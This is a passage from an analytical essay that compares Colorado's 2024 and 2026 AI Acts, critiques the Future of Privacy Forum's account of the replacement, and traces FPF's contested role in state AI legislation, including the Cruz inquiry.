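The main changes are to the information people receive. The notice before a decision can now be a prominent public posting, such as a link beside an application form, and it only has to disclose that the business uses covered ADMT and how to get more information. After an adverse outcome, the business must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. It no longer has to state the "principal reason or reasons", a change FPF does not mention. A bank could apparently tell an applicant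 that software had scored her application and that the bank had refused the loan, without explaining the low score, although federal credit law separately requires reasons.

People have to ask for the name of the system and the types and sources of data it used. The deployer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. People can correct factual errors in their data but not opinions, predictions or scores.

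FPF is also wrong about deadlines. Rice's chart lists a 45-day limit for answering requests under the 2024 Act, and the later post notes that the new law has no equivalent. The 2024 Act had no such limit, although Colorado's privacy law does. FPF also omits a deadline that the new law adds, which requires businesses to send notice of an adverse outcome within 30 days of the decision.

Rice correctly points out that human review is now available only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets a business refuse a review by citing its cost. But the new law also defines the review much more strictly, a change missing from both her chart and the post. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A business can therefore no longer comply by having an employee glance at the score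 and approve it.

### The cure period and liability

The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The new framework drops the duty of care, the presumption and the affirmative defence. Instead, the attorney general must normally notify a business and give it 60 days to cure a violation before suing.

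Rice concludes that the new law has "fewer safe harbors", which is true of their number. But for many businesses the cure period is much more useful than the old defence, because they don't have to discover the violation themselves or follow any framework. FPF's account omits the cure period's limits. The attorney general offers a cure only where one seems possible and need not do so for knowing or repeated violations. The provision also expires on 1 January 2030.

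The new law relies on existing state law for discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a developer may escape liability if a deployer used its product in an unintended way. Rice writes more broadly that developers are liable when their technology functions as designed. Under the statute, however, courts divide responsibility according to "relative fault", and intended use is only one condition for holding a developer liable. By its terms, the Act creates no new private right of action, so it is unclear how far it lets workers sue software makers that existing law did not already reach.

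The statute limits indemnification, in which one party agrees to cover another's liability. It voids terms that protect either a developer or a deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. FPF's post mentions only that deployers "cannot contractually shift liability to developers", but developers generally can't shift theirs to deployers either. As an exception, a developer can enforce a deployer's promise to cover its losses if the deployer used the product in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required information. Both sides can still buy insurance.

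FPF also warns that court cases may become less predictable without prescribed controls or safe harbours. This seems overstated, because the old presumption and defence never applied to lawsuits under civil rights law, though businesses do lose an agreed set of documents that might have helped to show good conduct. FPF gives sounder practical advice when it tells developers to specify the proper uses of their products clearly and deployers to keep proof that they followed those instructions.

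### The attorney general's rules

Under the statute, the attorney general "shall adopt rules" on notices after adverse decisions and on individual rights by 1 January 2027. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also describes this rulemaking as required. The Future of Privacy Forum mistakenly writes that the attorney general "may" make these rules. The word "may" applies to a separate, general power to clarify the rest of the Act, including the meaning of "materially influence". Because that power is general, Rice's chart is also wrong to limit rulemaking to particular topics. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) likewise distinguishes required from optional rules in the August draft.

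That draft, filed on 11 August, covers much more than the statute does. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, it specifies what employers must tell rejected applicants, who can carry out a human review and what records to keep. It also lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

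The department had not issued final rules when it held its hearing on 26 October, and the interim draft of 6 October appears to be the latest published version as of early December 2026. The rules would take effect with the Act on 1 January. The department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw, representing the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of businesses' obligations under them. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

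### A rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a Denver company with 40 full-time employees advertises a job and receives 200 applications. Hiring software the company bought from a developer ranks the applicants, and a manager interviews only the top 20. The company rejects the applicant ranked 150th.

Under the 2024 Act, the company could have qualified for the small-deployer exemption and skipped the risk programme and impact assessment. It would still have had to tell the applicant about the software beforehand and then explain the main reasons for rejecting her. If the software had missed two years of experience listed on her CV, she could have corrected the error and appealed. The company would have had to allow human review of the appeal if technically feasible, which it almost certainly was, because the manager could read her CV.

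If the company discovered that the software had discriminated unlawfully against women, it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. It could have earned the presumption of reasonable care fairly easily, since it only had to meet the duties that still applied to it. But if it had forgotten to send the notices, it would have lost the presumption and needed the affirmative defence. A company excused from running a risk programme would probably not have followed the frameworks that the defence required, so the exemption would have saved it money but left it more exposed after a mistake.

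The 2026 Act also covers the company, because the ranking determined whom the manager interviewed and the Act has no exemption for a company of its size. The company can post the advance notice beside the application form, but it must write to the applicant within 30 days of rejecting her, describing the decision and the software's role. She has a right to correct the missing experience, but not the ranking itself. She can also ask for a human review, though the company may argue that reviewing many rejected applications would cost too much. If it agrees to a review, a trained reviewer with the power to reverse the decision must read her CV.

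If the company sends no notice, the attorney general will normally give it 60 days to fix the violation. The applicant can't sue over the missing notice. If she believes the ranking discriminated against her, she can bring a claim under existing anti-discrimination law, as she could have under the 2024 Act. A court that found both the company and the developer liable would divide responsibility by their relative fault, and neither could use a contract to make the other pay its share.

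## FPF's stance as the law was attacked, delayed and replaced

In FPF's policy brief, Rice and colleagues did not recommend keeping, amending or repealing the 2024 Act. Rice's other writing from that spring was much more favourable to it.

The Connecticut Senate passed the sister bill, SB 2, on 24 April 2024. The next day, in the Future of Privacy Forum post *Setting the Stage*, Rice called it "a groundbreaking step" and looked forward to working with its sponsor, James Maroney, to "build upon and refine this framework". On 6 May, while a House vote was pending, Rice (2024) wrote in the Connecticut Mirror, a news site, that new rules for businesses' use of AI were "as inevitable as they are necessary". She ended by asking whether Connecticut would "seize its opportunity". FPF says it typically does not endorse specific bills, but this article effectively endorsed SB 2.

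A week after Polis signed the Colorado law, Rice (2024) welcomed it in *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act*, calling the state "a trailblazer". Civil rights laws from the 1960s already apply to AI in theory, she wrote, but applying them in practice is "murky and lacks transparency". She argued that the Act would fill that gap by requiring testing, documentation and oversight. She accepted that it "may not be perfect" and invited "reasonable revisions".

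Rice also pointed to positive recognition from IBM, Microsoft, the software trade association BSA, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology. That recognition did not mean they were all content. Matt Scherer, who traced the bill to a human resources company's model legislation, worked for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

### A seat on the legislative task force

FPF also took part in the official review of the law by a legislative task force. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists Rice as one of its 26 members. Robert Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Scherer was also a member.

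At the second meeting of the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, on 16 September 2024, Rice gave an overview of the 2024 Act and of AI legislation in other states, for which the task force's *Agenda* (2024) set aside 45 minutes. The Colorado General Assembly lists FPF's brief among the materials for that meeting, so it was background reading for the people who had to recommend changes to the law. The materials also include a survey of state bills by Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), *U.S. State AI Legislation*.

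Rice's positions as a member are less clear. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes a task force divided between public interest groups and the technology industry. At the last hearing, on 31 January 2025, some members wanted to extend the small-business exemption to developers, while others warned that this would weaken accountability. Representative Brianna Titone, the vice chair, argued that a company's impact mattered more than its size, since a small startup can affect millions of people. Industry members also said that disclosures could reveal trade secrets to competitors and foreign adversaries. Neither Byte Back's account nor the task force's report attributes a position on these issues to Rice.

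The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force sorted the disputes by how hard they would be to settle. It thought members could eventually agree on a clearer definition of consequential decisions and on what developers should tell deployers. Members firmly disagreed about the duty of care, the meaning of "substantial factor", the small-business exemption, the right to appeal and a chance for businesses to cure violations, so the task force made no substantive recommendation on those issues.

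In December, Champoux (2024) presented *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* to the task force on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a national technology trade group. He asked lawmakers to restore a chance to cure violations, to stop requiring businesses to report their own discrimination, and to replace the right to appeal with a way to report concerns to the attorney general. The 2026 Act made the first two changes but kept a right to appeal for consumers.

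### The dispute over FPF's neutrality

As the task force finished its work, the lawmakers' working group that FPF convened came under attack. In December 2024 its members had published an open letter through IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. They said they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and would soon release draft models, though a model written by some members would not necessarily be endorsed by the others. According to MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills*, members planned to introduce bills based on the Colorado and Connecticut legislation in a dozen or more states. MultiState had found 11 such bills in seven states within the first few weeks of 2025. FPF presented the group as a place to learn and share ideas, but some members were now using it to spread one type of law.

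The AI policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) objected to that type of law in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*. He argued that impact assessments might suit a bank's model for predicting loan repayments, which has one use, but not a system like ChatGPT, which a business can use in thousands of ways. He suggested that a plumber might have to write an assessment before using a language model to draft invoices. That example does not fit Colorado, because plumbing was not among the eight fields its law covered.

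Ball also wrote that the bills "seem to have emerged" from the working group, since the sponsors in Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. FPF's list of committee members includes them all.

Three days later, FPF's chief executive wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that FPF "does not press lawmakers to adopt any particular regulatory approach" and does not draft bills (Polonetsky, 2025). He also wrote that the United States needed a federal approach to AI. Polis had wanted one too, and when he signed the 2024 Act he invited Congress to replace it with a national scheme before it took effect, according to the National Law Review.

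This did not satisfy Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. On 24 January he asked Polonetsky on social media about FPF's part in promoting the legislation, and Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator". The exchange appears in *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, a news report that R Street reposted.

Consumer groups disliked the bills for the opposite reason. According to the same report, they argued that a business could escape the requirements by having one employee rubber-stamp a system's output. A consumer advocate who testified to the multistate group in January wrote for the Consumer Federation of America that most of the invited speakers came from industry and proposed ways to weaken the bills. EPIC, Consumer Reports and the labour federation AFL-CIO also pointed out loopholes. These complaints make it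 hard to see the group as serving the left, but they do not prove that FPF was neutral, since an organisation can favour a compromise that both sides dislike.

FPF left the working group on 25 February 2025. In a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to an older press release, Polonetsky blamed "inaccurate claims" by opponents of state AI laws. He wrote that FPF was withdrawing to keep misperceptions about the group from damaging its nonpartisan reputation.

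He also wrote that FPF did not work to import "European-style regulation" and that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that this model would not work in the United States. In her Connecticut article nine months earlier, Rice had praised SB 2 for drawing on lessons from the European Union's AI Act. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since a state can learn from a European law without copying it, but FPF was now distancing itself from a European influence that Rice had presented as a strength.

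The campaign against the bills continued after the withdrawal. The next day, Thierer's (2025) *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* urged Connecticut legislators to reject Maroney's new version. In April, Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* reported that the working group was "on pause". Maroney expected it to continue with a new organiser and said FPF had been "purely providing administrative support".

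### Senator Cruz's letter

By then FPF faced a congressional inquiry. On 7 April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky asking for the names of FPF's registered lobbyists and of all staff who had worked with the multistate group (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He also requested a list of every meeting on AI that FPF had taken part in since January 2024, and set a deadline of 21 April. FPF does not appear to have published a reply.

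Cruz mainly questioned whether federal grants awarded under President Biden had influenced FPF's work with the states. He gave no evidence that they had, and Polonetsky had already denied it. Cruz wrote more specifically that FPF had changed the title of a February 2024 press release and removed a reference to Biden's executive order on AI after President Trump revoked the order. If so, FPF was at least trying to look less attached to the previous administration, but this has no bearing on who wrote the Colorado law.

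The claim about Colorado is in a footnote that lists the Colorado, Virginia and Texas measures as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance". Only Colorado's was a law. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed his state's bill in March, and the Texas bill was still before the legislature. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, a press release about the letter, went further and called FPF "a key player" in creating the Texas bill. Polonetsky had said in February that FPF played no role in the bill and that its sponsor had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group.

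For Colorado, the word "assistance" is fair if it means organising meetings and bringing in experts. Cruz cited the Future of Privacy Forum's own May 2024 announcement, which credited the group with helping to inform the Act, and a comment letter on SB 2 that FPF sent to the Connecticut legislature in February 2024. But he did not identify any provision that FPF wrote, and according to the known drafting history, Maroney and Rodriguez prepared the text themselves. Rice dates Rodriguez's first discussion drafts to late autumn 2023.

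FPF was neutral about who could speak to the lawmakers, but in 2024 it was not neutral about whether states should pass this kind of law, so "neutral facilitator" is not quite right either. FPF may well have run the meetings fairly and left the agenda to lawmakers, but the FPF official most closely involved had publicly urged Connecticut to adopt a bill sponsored by the chair of the lawmakers' group, and had said she wanted to keep refining it with him.

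### The failed amendment and the delay

Rodriguez had promised the task force that the legislature would eventually amend the law. The first attempt, SB 25-318, came in the final days of the 2025 regular session. The session ended without a vote on the bill, according to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*.

The National Law Review reported that the bill would have moved the law's start date from February 2026 to January 2027. Some duties would not have begun until April 2028 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and a year later for those with fewer than 100. A special session in August produced only a delay to 30 June 2026.

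Polis still wanted to reduce the burden on business, industry wanted narrower definitions and fewer duties, and a coalition of labour, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups continued to support the law. In its 2026 post on the replacement, the Future of Privacy Forum describes the whole episode only as "failed negotiations in 2025". It does not explain why the talks failed or whether FPF had wanted the amendment, a delay or the original law, and the omission is not evidence that FPF favoured any of the three.

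In October 2025, FPF published *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), which identifies five main trends from that year's legislative sessions. Its companion, *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), tabulates what happened to 210 bills affecting industry. The first of the five trends was that lawmakers had moved away from sweeping AI frameworks towards narrower laws based on transparency. Rice had written in 2024 that Colorado, which had passed a sweeping framework, was setting a precedent for other states. The report describes the move to narrower laws without presenting it as FPF's recommendation, but the trend fits what Colorado did seven months later.

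### FPF's explanation of the 2026 Act

After the 2025 talks failed, Polis convened a working group to find a version that protected consumers but was easier for businesses to comply with. The Future of Privacy Forum gives several reasons why the law changed. Polis had had doubts from the start, and some industry groups said compliance would cost small businesses too much. Other critics thought the law reflected an ideology, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later raised the same objection in a constitutional challenge. Legislatures had also turned against regulation in 2025, and no other state had passed a comparable law.

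Most of this is convincing, but two points need qualifying. In his letter, Polis was concerned that a patchwork of different state laws could harm innovation and competition, but FPF quotes him as if he were talking about the Colorado law itself. The argument about small businesses applied mainly to those that build AI, because the small-business exemption covered only deployers.

FPF also leaves out pressure from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that opposed state AI laws and cited Colorado's as a harmful example. It is hard to know how much the order affected legislators who had been trying to amend the law since early 2025, but it gave them another reason to act.

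FPF mentions the xAI suit only in passing and does not assess its merits. The legislature repealed the algorithmic discrimination duties before they took effect, so a challenge to them would have lost most of its practical purpose.

FPF suggests that each side won some of the changes. The higher threshold for covered technology matched Polis's aims, while the broader definition of decisions and the shorter list of exemptions may have come from consumer advocates. FPF also attributes some of the new wording to a change of drafters, because Rodriguez had borrowed heavily from privacy law and the governor's office did not. FPF marks these informed guesses with words such as "likely" and "may" and does not cite any negotiator as a source.

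### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

More broadly, FPF attributes the differences between the two Acts to different philosophies of regulation. Under the first, the state tells businesses in advance what they must do to control a risk, while the second lets businesses decide how to manage the risk and holds them liable if they cause harm. FPF thinks that a large, cautious company may prefer detailed rules because it can afford to follow them and wants to know what the law requires. A startup may prefer vaguer law because it would rather risk a lawsuit that might never come than spend scarce money on compliance. FPF concludes that Colorado moved towards the second approach because Polis wanted to help startups.

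FPF compares the approaches almost entirely by what different kinds of company would prefer, and does not say which is better. People whom the software rejects also have an interest in the choice. Liability deters discrimination only if victims can find out about it and prove it.

Suppose a bias assessment costs an employer $30,000 and would prevent discrimination that costs applicants $200,000. An employer certain to have to compensate them would pay for the assessment. But if the applicants had only a 5% chance of discovering the problem, suing and winning, the employer's expected cost would be $10,000, and it would save money by skipping the assessment. A low chance is realistic because a rejected applicant usually sees only her own result.

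Advance rules have the opposite weakness, because careful and harmless businesses also have to pay. If only one employer in a hundred used software that discriminated, requiring an assessment from all of them would cost $3 million to prevent $200,000 of harm. The better choice therefore depends on how often the software discriminates and how often its victims can prove it, but FPF doesn't estimate either rate.

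FPF's description of the change as a shift "from prescriptive controls to liability allocation" also makes the 2026 Act sound like a fuller substitute for the old law than it is. People could already sue over discrimination before either Act, so apart from its rules on sharing liability, the 2026 Act mainly removed duties without replacing them.

FPF's account therefore leans slightly towards the replacement, mostly because it takes a business's point of view. This is understandable in a post partly for corporate members, and FPF does warn them that court cases may become less predictable. But it does not return to Rice's 2024 argument that existing civil rights law was too murky to deal with AI on its own. If that was right, Colorado has restored much of the problem that the 2024 Act was meant to solve. FPF describes the state's experience only as "critical data" for the debate over whether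 such systems need special rules.

FPF did not expect the legislature to revise the law again soon. Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's main sponsor, had led it through the negotiations, but he was retiring. Titone might seek further revisions, but FPF thought they were unlikely to pass without a sponsor in a position like Rodriguez's. FPF expected the attorney general's rules to have more influence on how the law would work in practice.
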